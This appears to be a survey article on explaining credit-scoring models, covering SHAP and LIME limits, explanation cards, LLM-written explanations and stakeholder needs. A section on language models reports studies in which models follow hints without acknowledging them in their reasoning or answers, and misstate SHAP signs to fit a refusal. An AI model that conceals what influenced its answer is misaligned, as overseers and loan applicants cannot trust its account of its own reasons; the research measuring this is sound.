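| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient can assume | Guarantee that makes it informative |
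|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | Limited slopes that change slowly | The slopes change slowly within a stated distance, and have a known limit |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth | Attributions stay nearly the same for similar applicants |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth | There are no exceptions |
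| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth | No smaller change reverses the decision |

The guarantee for SHAP comes from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group.

The result for SHAP is the least obvious, because SHAP runs the model on applications from all over the data and not just near the applicant. SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for mixed applications, each of which shares at least one value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of the other applicants in a compartment too small to contain any of these mixed applications. It can then give those applicants any scores without changing any SHAP value, as long as scores elsewhere are adjusted to keep the average the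 same.

The same argument applies to an additive model made of such trees, even though SHAP's attributions for additive models are exact. Each attribution is the height of that input's curve at the applicant's value, measured from the curve's average. This gives only one point on the curve, and if the curve can jump anywhere, a reader cannot infer the rest from that point. An explainable boosting machine avoids this problem by showing the whole curve.

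Limiting the depth helps less when a model combines many trees. For a tree with K levels, the proof relies on samples of at least 2ᴷ applicants, or 16 for four levels. But if the bank wrote out its 500 four-level boosted trees as one large tree, a path through it could involve 2,000 tests. The proof would then need at least 2²⁰⁰⁰ applicants, a number with 603 digits. SHAP is formally informative about such a model, but the theorem does not guarantee that it rules anything out on a sample that a bank could collect.

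Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations in their current form are hard to justify for audits and other high-stakes uses, unless the developer vouches for the simplicity of the model or the stability of the explanation. They argue that an explanation of one decision, if it is informative at all, must also be about other inputs, because LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all probe the model at other inputs. This is their reply to the objection that a local explanation need not reveal how the model treats other people. An applicant who plans to pay off a debt is also asking about another input, the application they will send next year.

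The test shows only whether an explanation conveys any information, and Günther and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how much. The result also depends on the worst models that the recipient cannot rule out. A data scientist who knows that the output of the bank's model rises steadily with income can learn more from the same SHAP values than an applicant who knows nothing about the model.

### Whether attributions show what to change

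Loan officers and applicants often have specific questions, such as whether a higher income would help or whether the model uses the postcode. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines how well attributions answer such questions about small changes to one input.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have had alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the applicant.

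Suppose a loan officer uses such attributions to decide whether raising an input would raise the score. Any rule for reading the attributions has two worst-case success rates, one for models where raising the input helps and one for models where it doesn't. Always answering "it helps" gives rates of 100% and 0%, while tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the two rates add up to at most 100% for any rule based only on the attributions, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

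The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant. A model can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution. With one input and one reference applicant, the attribution is the difference between the two applicants' scores. For example, the reference applicant's debt might be 10% of income and the refused applicant's 40%. If the score is 0.50 at both levels but 0.60 at 25%, debt gets an attribution of zero, although paying some of it off would raise the score. If the score instead falls from 0.50 at 10% to 0.30 at 20% and then stays level, debt gets an attribution of −0.20, although cutting it from 40% to 30% would not change the score.

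The theorem assumes that the inputs vary continuously, that the baseline includes people unlike the applicant, and that the model could be any of a rich family of functions. Neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and attributions describe linear models correctly.

A worst case might never come up in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved each input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range to see how the network responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, both at identifying the direction of an input's effect and at telling whether it had a noticeable effect at all. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the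 tables, probably because the networks trained on them were fairly simple. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. The experiments did not include boosted trees, so they are only indirect evidence about credit models of that kind.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model enough times to answer it. If the score cannot change faster than the input does, by their formula five runs give a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of noticing whether a 5% change in one input can move the score by 1%. For ten inputs that may act together, it takes roughly 20,000 runs. A bank can easily run its own credit model that many times, but an applicant usually cannot run it at all.

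### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used post-hoc explanation methods at technology and financial firms in the United States. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal for which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting against refusal.

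Nearly all of them ignored differences in the size of the numbers. They were right to, because a LIME weight is a slope and a SHAP value is a share of the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. They compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures, such as the share of the top ten inputs that two explanations have in common. They then tested six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different types of model.

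*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a more recent study of credit risk models, shows the same pattern in lending data. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall, but they put 8 of the 28 possible pairs of those shared inputs in opposite orders. LIME's most important input, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh for SHAP. A validator who wants to know roughly which inputs matter would get similar answers from both methods, but the "main reason" given in a letter to an applicant could depend on which method the bank used.

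The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that LIME, a common form of SHAP and six other methods approximate the model with a simpler function, but over different neighbourhoods and with different definitions of a good fit. LIME's weights depend on how far the altered copies differ from the applicant, while SHAP's values depend on the baseline. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

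Even the way the bank records its data can change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tested what happens when a data team sorts one continuous input into bands without changing the model. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases. But in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP values changed by a large amount while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same, which is a reason to trust a SHAP ranking more than the exact values.

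Explanations also depend on the type of model used. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between the attributions of models that made the same predictions. Both SHAP and LIME gave systematically different attributions for tree-based and linear models. If a bank replaced a linear model with a tree-based one, an applicant might get the same refusal for different reasons. Each explanation could be faithful to its own model, but neither would be the only reasonable account of why the applicant is a bad risk.

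Krishna and colleagues also gave 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. *XALIGN* (2026) suggests displaying the disagreement as a warning. On German credit data, LIME and one version of SHAP both gave the youngest age groups positive attributions and several older groups negative ones, but another version of SHAP did not fully confirm this. All the methods were more consistent about the loan's length and amount. An analyst could then report the effect of the loan's length with some confidence and describe the effect of age as uncertain.

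Disagreement between explanation methods is a useful warning, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Günther and colleagues argue that uninformative explanations remain uninformative however many are collected. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients both performed close to guessing on the same tasks, so a data scientist would have gained little by checking one against the other.

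### How short a faithful explanation can be

Better methods might fix some of these faults, but they cannot fix them all. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (May 2026), Suzuki and Wang proved that when a task is complex and the model performs well, an explanation cannot be both short and completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful if a computer could use it to work out the model's output probabilities to any precision. They use shortness as a stand-in for being understandable, because people can read and remember only so much.

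Their inequality is, in words,

model's average surprise + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs,

apart from a constant and a small term that grows with the logarithm of the length. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct output, so a good model has low surprise. The complexity of an output is its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it from the input.

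A short, completely faithful explanation of a model that performs well could be used to compress the correct output. A computer could recover the model's probabilities from the explanation, then use a code to pick out the correct output. More probable outputs get shorter codes, so the code's length is about equal to the output's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the output is under the model. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that produces the output. If the output is complex, even the shortest such program is long, so either the explanation must be long or the surprisal must be high.

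A single yes-or-no credit decision is one bit long, so the inequality does not stop a bank from explaining it briefly. The inequality matters for long outputs, such as a refusal letter, or for many decisions taken together.

Counting shows how severe the limit can be for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions as arbitrary as coin tosses. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, notes that at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 rules can be described in k bits or fewer, because there are only that many descriptions. For 20 bits, that is about 2.1 million rules. Each matches about 500 of the 1,000 decisions, give or take 16, and the best typically matches no more than about 580, or 58%, by chance. The best 100-bit rule would match about 68%. For almost any such list, reproducing every decision takes about 1,000 bits, as many as the list itself.

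Real lending decisions are far more regular than coin tosses, since they follow from income, debts and payment history. A short rule may reproduce most of what the bank's model does, and the limit affects only the irregular remainder. Nobody can calculate the size of that remainder, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang rely instead on the plausible guess that if a short program could write good text, researchers would probably not have needed huge models to do it.

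The proof also applies only to complete faithfulness. It does not rule out a short explanation that is right in 99% of cases, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on such explanations to future work. Rao proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, but that an explanation for one region of the data can be much simpler than one for the whole model. An applicant needs an explanation only for the region around their own application, while a validator who has to vouch for the model across all applicants needs one for the whole model, which may have to be much more complex.

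Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the purpose at hand. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, had already argued that partial explanations can be good enough. Sarkar describes explanations as lossy compression, which discards more detail as models grow because people cannot absorb any more than before. But people also leave out detail when they explain themselves to each other. An employee who arrives late and blames a cancelled bus omits almost everything that happened that morning, but still tells the manager what they wanted to know because the two share an understanding of the question. An applicant and a bank often lack that shared understanding, so the applicant may think a partial explanation covers more than it does.

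### Stating where an explanation holds

Günther and colleagues give an example of how this happens. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 a year and $4,000 in her account applies for a loan. The bank's system refuses her and suggests raising her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

Her plan rests on assumptions that the bank never confirmed. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, and that a balance of $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. If she passes the advice on to a friend in a similar position, she also assumes that it applies to people like her. With a scorecard, she could check all this. A complex model, however, might approve a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 a year and a balance of exactly $14,000 but reject applicants who differ slightly, so she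 could be turned down for saving too much. The counterfactual would still be correct, because that one application would have succeeded.

Günther and colleagues therefore propose that whoever supplies the explanation add an explanation card, a short text describing where the explanation holds and where it does not. To write one, the bank has to run further checks on its model. For the applicant with $4,000, it would look for ranges of age, income and balance within which the model approves everyone, and print them next to the advice. Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual is informative in their sense if the model approves everyone in a region around it, or if it works equally well for everyone in a region around the applicant. A counterfactual that meets neither condition is not informative, even if a higher balance never counts against an applicant.

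Their sample card is for a different applicant, whom a decision tree trained on old German credit data refused for lack of savings. The card advises opening a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice still holds for larger deposits, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a new job or another dependant might change the decision. Without the warning about checking accounts, an applicant might follow the advice but naturally open both kinds of account at the same bank, and so lose the loan.

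A card for SHAP is harder to write because the numbers have no such direct meaning. Suppose a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a chart of other patients shows the value rising to zero at 53. The doctor can't safely conclude from this that the model would rate the patient as a higher risk at 53. In one of the models that Günther and colleagues tested, the predicted risk fell with age even though the chart rose, because changing a patient's age also changed the SHAP values of the other inputs. Their card takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each, and draws the highest and lowest resulting changes in the prediction as a band around the chart. The doctor can use the chart to judge how the prediction would change with age only if this band is narrow.

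A card cannot make a complicated model simple. If the advice holds only in a tiny region, an accurate card will mainly show the applicant that the advice is fragile. The bank could also replace its model before she applies again, which would make the card out of date. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users, so nobody knows whether applicants who read one draw fewer wrong conclusions than those who read only the advice.

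## Explanations written by language models

A bank can use a language model to explain a credit model's behaviour to applicants. How far anyone can trust the explanation depends on what it is based on. If a loan officer asks a language model for a recommendation and then for its reasons, the model generates both from the same conversation. If the decision came from boosted trees or a list of lending rules, the language model only rewords the SHAP values or the rules, and the bank can check the text against them. Researchers can also study the numbers a language model computes while writing, rather than what it writes about itself.

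### Asking a language model for its own reasons

A language model writes one token at a time, computing each from the text so far. It produces an explanation in the same way, from the application, the officer's question and its own earlier answer. This process doesn't guarantee that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the recommendation. Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps influence the answer, but they can omit other factors that also influenced it.

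Suppose the officer adds to the request, "I'd turn this one down, but I'm not sure." The model recommends refusal and cites the applicant's debts. The bank can test whether the remark mattered by deleting it and asking again several times. If the model now usually recommends approval, the remark influenced the recommendation, and an explanation that mentions only debts is unfaithful.

Researchers run this test by asking a model each multiple-choice exam question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer A. If the hint changes the model's answer to A, they check whether the chain of thought mentions relying on it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models followed such hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged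 it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The share of hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that came from a user's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that came from an earlier answer of their own. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers, which are often all that a user reads.

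Anthropic had written in its model documentation that tests of whether models acknowledge using hints no longer worked, because its recent models had largely stopped using them. Redwood Research (2026), in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, tested thirty models and found that all of them still followed some hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely said so. All thirty models were less likely to acknowledge a correct hint than a wrong one, by a median of 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. If the same holds for lending, a loan officer who shares a correct hunch with a model may mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

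The exact percentages deserve little weight. The newest closed models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentions. The percentages also depend on which language model judges whether the reasoning admits using the hint. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgements than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, and Redwood Research could not say which was right.

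Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested the final answer instead. They gave each model a question with a user's suggestion and asked it to end by naming any information that its answer depended on. They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer at most once without it. If the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, the suggestion had not mattered. A perfect model would credit every influential suggestion and no others. Balanced accuracy combines the two requirements:

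½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited).

For GPT-5.5 this is ½ × (0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50.

| Model | Credits a suggestion that changed its answer | Credits a suggestion that did not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
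| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest balanced accuracy of the eleven leading models in the test. Suggestions rarely changed these models' answers. Wrong suggestions did so on at most 5.9% of trivia questions and 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions. But when a suggestion did change an answer, most of the models' responses usually didn't mention that it had.

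Training can make models' explanations more accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on examples of their own answers, each ending with a correct statement of what the answer had depended on. Balanced accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. When they trained one of these models to acknowledge suggestions in its chain of thought, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the chain of thought but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer. A bank that rents a closed model usually cannot retrain it this way, but it can delete the officer's remark and run the request again.

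*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) extends that idea to a whole prompt. Its method, a variant of LIME, scores every word by its effect on the model's output, without access to the model's internals.

### Turning SHAP values into sentences

A language model that rewords SHAP values adds no information to them, and it can misreport them. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that detects misreporting automatically. A language model reads the finished text and extracts the rank, sign and value given for each of the four most important inputs. The system then compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for correction.

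*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that 86% of sign errors presented an input that had counted in a person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Sign accuracy was lowest on the German credit data, mainly because some favourable values sound unfavourable. For example, having no checking account raised applicants' scores, but the language models often wrote that it had counted against them. The models either relied on assumptions about lending or misstated the facts to fit the refusal.

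### When one true reason is not enough

When a decision follows fixed rules, a language model that rewords those rules can mislead people without writing anything false. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, anyone with less than a year in their job, and anyone who has missed a payment in the past twelve months. An applicant has debts of 45%, started a new job six months ago and recently missed a payment. The language model writes, "We refused your application because your debts exceed 40% of your income." This is true, but it omits the other two reasons. The applicant pays the debts down to 35% and applies again the next month, and the bank refuses again.

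| What the applicant changes | Debt rule | Job rule | Payment rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refused |
| Debt | Pass | Refuse | Refuse | Refused |
| Debt and time in job | Pass | Pass | Refuse | Refused |
| Debt, time in job and payment record | Pass | Pass | Pass | Approved |

There are eight ways to change some, all or none of these facts, and only changing all three leads to approval. In general, let each reason R₁, …, Rₖ be a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself, and let C be the set of facts that the explanation cites. Changing the facts in C can reverse the decision if and only if

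C shares at least one fact with every one of R₁, …, Rₖ.

Here the reasons are {debt}, {time in job} and {missed payment}, so an explanation that cites only debt leaves out two of them. If the three rules applied only to applicants without a guarantor, each reason would also include the lack of a guarantor. Giving any one reason in full would then be enough, because finding a guarantor would remove all three obstacles.

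*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) used this condition to measure how often language models' explanations of refusals could help. It covered seven rule systems. Four control access to computer systems, and the other three decide who qualifies for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. In one public-housing case, a family had too many assets and owned a suitable home. Either fact disqualified it, but the model Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets. In six of the seven systems, no single true reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons.

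Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations. When several rules led to the refusal, the five leading commercial models cited enough facts to make a reversal possible in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. Letting open models reason before answering gave most of the improvement of switching to a larger model, but cases with many obstacles remained hard. The leading models averaged 84% when there were four or more independent reasons for the refusal.

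Checking whether an explanation is correct does not catch this failure. Of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused even after changing the facts cited. Arunkumar V also had language models judge whether the reasons were true. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings hardly separated useful explanations from useless ones. When the models were asked instead whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated a useful explanation above a useless one in about 97% of comparisons.

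Asking three models to say what the person should change made almost no difference, but asking 14 open models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised their success rates by 14 to 61 percentage points. A bank that has its rules in software can do better still by computing all the reasons and giving them to the language model. Three small models given the reasons this way averaged a 95% success rate.

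Even these figures are generous, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even if the text does not suggest that change. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, following the advice exactly led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so they do not show how often real applicants face several obstacles. Some applicants cannot fix the problem, for example if the rule concerns citizenship, and the study did not measure whether the models tell them so.

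Boosted trees have no list of rules to compute reasons from. A counterfactual explanation does not need one, because it describes a change that would reverse the decision, and that change has to address every factor that prevented a different outcome. The language model must then include the whole change in the letter, not just the part that sounds most important.

### Feeling informed and being informed

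*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and from its utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals). Language models write fluently, so their explanations can be highly plausible even when they are wrong or useless.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured how informed people felt. They showed 128 people seven charts, including SHAP and LIME charts and one about credit risk, once alone and once with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. They did not test whether participants understood the charts or could tell a good prediction from a bad one.

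The gain in trust is also hard to interpret because claims about the charts' benefits, rather than a better understanding of the charts, may have led some participants to trust the prediction more. Truss and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end its explanations with the benefits for real users and to mention any known improvements in accuracy. Its text about a factory inspection chart, for example, said that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

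*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) also tested understanding and reliance. Each of 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same explanations through a chat with set questions, and one of the two chats steered people towards the factors they had used in their own decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and put the results into words.

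| Explanation | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with set questions | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat steered to the user's own factors | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Without explanations, people who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time when the AI was wrong. With the GPT-4 assistant, they kept it only 11% of the time, which is severe overreliance. People who had started with the wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one somewhat more often with explanations, but the increase was statistically significant only for the plain chat with set questions. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

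Participants rated every format about equally useful and clear. To test understanding, the researchers also compared the three factors that each person named as most important with SHAP's ranking for the AI. The group with the GPT-4 assistant scored significantly worse on this test than the groups with the dashboard or the other chats. The test is rough, since someone could understand the AI's reasons and still prefer their own. The abstract reports better understanding with a chat than with the dashboard, but no gain was statistically significant.

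GPT-4 is now an old model, and other research has been more favourable. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites early evidence that conversational explanations help people answer questions about a model faster and understand it better than static displays do, but warns of overreliance. A bank that surveys its loan officers about a new assistant may therefore get good ratings from officers who have become worse at catching the credit model's mistakes. To find out, the bank would have to test them on cases where it already knows the model is wrong.

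### Reading a language model's internal workings

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal workings to find out how it computes its outputs. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. These numbers are a record of the calculation, so an explanation based on them does not rely on what the model writes about itself. But the numbers have no labels, and researchers can make mistakes when they translate them into words.

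A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict something from a language model's activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. The probes did as well before the model had written any reasoning as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and they did better than it once the reasoning was complete. Activations can therefore reveal an influence that the written reasons leave out. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, turn the activations at each layer into words to trace where the written reasoning departs from the computation.

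Other tools describe activations more broadly. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into a small number of active features, each with a short label. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of them, and an activation oracle answers questions about them. All three have helped researchers find hidden behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

They were much less useful for ordinary behaviour in a test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). The researchers began with unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading variables. They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversations and asked it to predict whether particular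 edits would change the behaviour. Access to the three tools did not improve its predictions.

The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. For the misread code, such a tool might report that the model is processing variable names and number ranges without saying that the names caused the mistake. The test covered only tools that read activations. Researchers can find causes more directly by altering activations and observing what happens, but Karvonen and colleagues excluded this method because it would have come close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict.

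These tools also cover little of a model at a time. Each request in the test covered at most 32 tokens of a conversation, and the sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features for each. Such a list describes only a few moments in one conversation, and a complete account of a large model would be too long for anyone to read.

The tools require the model's activations, so only people who run an open model or work for the provider can use them. A bank that uses a closed model over the internet normally receives only text. Even with access, someone has to choose which tokens to examine and interpret noisy descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 got no benefit from the tools, even after another model spent a night improving the instructions for each one. A loan officer or a validator without specialist training is unlikely to do better.

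Editing prompts is more practical for a bank, which only has to send text to the model and compare the answers. Karvonen and colleagues automated the process with a language model that ran 5 to 15 experiments for each behaviour, for about $1 to $2 per investigation. A validator could use the same approach to check whether an officer's remark, an applicant's name or the order of the documents affects a lending recommendation. Each result is solid evidence about that case. Karvonen and colleagues are more cautious about the explanations their system wrote from its results, because many were probably partly wrong or missed an important cause.

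## What each group in and around an organisation needs explained

A validator who can spend an afternoon on one case has time to run a dozen edited prompts, but a loan officer with a customer waiting does not. The two also need to know different things, so a bank that checks only whether its explanations are faithful to the model may still leave out what each of them needs.

Four properties of an explanation matter besides faithfulness. Completeness is how much of the relevant model behaviour it covers. Stability means that similar cases get similar explanations. Brevity is how little the recipient has to take in, and actionability is whether the explanation helps them decide what to do next. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that an explanation's use determines how complete it must be. SHAP values are arithmetically complete, but they can hide an interaction that a validator needs to know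 about.

| Person | Question | What the answer has to support | Property that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Did a fault in the data or the model cause this refusal? | Correcting the data or retraining the model | Faithfulness |
| Loan officer | Is the model likely to be wrong about this applicant? | Following or overriding the score | Faithfulness, for this one case |
| Applicant who wants a loan later | What would get me approved? | Changing something and applying again | Actionability |
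| Applicant who disputes the refusal | Did the bank use wrong or improper information about me? | Contesting the decision | Completeness |
| Manager | Is the model good enough to use, and where does it fail? | Approving, restricting or withdrawing it | Brevity |
| Model validator | Does the model rely on anything it shouldn't, for any group of applicants? | Passing the model or sending it back | Completeness |
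| Supervisor | Does the bank treat similar applicants alike, and can it show why? | Accepting the bank's controls or demanding changes | Stability |

The last column is a judgement based on the studies described below. Everyone in the table also needs explanations that are at least minimally faithful to the model. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* that the shortest possible feature attribution gives every input a zero, which is useless to anyone.

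People often receive an explanation designed for someone else. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes engineers who give decision-makers a ranked list of influential inputs and believe they have explained the model. The decision-makers, however, want to know how a feasible change would affect the prediction and whether they can trust the data. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies. These practitioners often used SHAP and LIME to understand their own models. They typically adapted explanations for other people, but still commonly had difficulty explaining models to non-technical colleagues and customers.

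### Ways of classifying stakeholders

The table sorts people mainly by role. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) distinguishes six roles. Creators build or own the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make the decisions. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the model, and examiners audit or investigate it.

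In their loan scenario, the employee who meets the applicant is an operator, and more senior staff are the executors because they set the rules that turn a score into a decision. An operator needs an explanation to pass on to the applicant, while an officer who can overrule the score needs one to help judge it. The six roles also include past borrowers, who are missing from the table above and may not know that the bank trained a model on their records. If a past borrower has a record deleted, a neural network stays the same until the bank retrains it, but a model that compares each applicant with stored past cases changes at once.

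Roles are a poor guide to what people know and want. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues note in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) that some schemes would class both doctors and patients as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, although they need quite different explanations. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports a study of two factories in which a director expected only data scientists to want to analyse the full model, but the process engineers wanted to as well. The list of roles also varies with its purpose. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites a transparency standard, IEEE P7001, whose five stakeholder groups include accident investigators and expert witnesses but no developers. It also cites interviews in which stakeholders did not always form clearly separate groups.

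A different approach starts from what people want. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed more than 100 publications and listed nearly thirty things that explanations are supposed to help people get from AI systems. They linked each to users, developers, affected parties, deployers or regulators, five classes that *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) still uses. In the loan example, the officer wants a usable system and a sound basis for trusting it. The applicant wants fair treatment, and the bank's management wants staff to accept the system.

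Langer and colleagues distinguish between a system having a property, such as fairness, and people being able to tell whether it does. An explanation can help an applicant see whether a credit model is fair, but the model becomes fairer only if someone uses that information to change it.

Most of the publications Langer and colleagues reviewed only claimed that explanations would give people what they want, and few tested this. When a publication did not say who wanted something, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a stakeholder class themselves, mostly by common sense. A bank could use their list to check whether it has forgotten anything, but would still have to ask its own staff and customers what they want.

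Suresh and colleagues describe people's knowledge and needs separately, and tie neither to a role. Knowledge can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned from experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A loan applicant who knows nothing about statistics may know from experience that short leases force people in their city to move often, which could reveal a flaw in a model that penalises recent moves. Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation of a lending model incomplete if it omits social context, such as past discrimination against whole neighbourhoods that shaped the data.

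One framework divides these needs into two long-term goals (understanding and trust), seven objectives such as improving a model or contesting a decision, and five smaller tasks. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, checking a prediction for discrimination helps an officer decide whether to use it and helps an applicant's lawyer challenge it.

Suresh and colleagues tested the scheme by using it to label 58 papers. Of these, 21 dealt with debugging or improving a model and 21 with justifying actions based on its output, but only seven dealt with contesting a decision and six with finding out how a system uses a person's data. The papers on the last two needs mostly made the legal case for them and offered few methods for meeting them.

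The scheme leaves out needs that an organisation imposes on people. In some of the papers, explanations were meant to persuade users, which is the deploying company's aim, not the user's. The scheme is also hard to apply in full, because nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 combinations, far more than a bank could design for separately.

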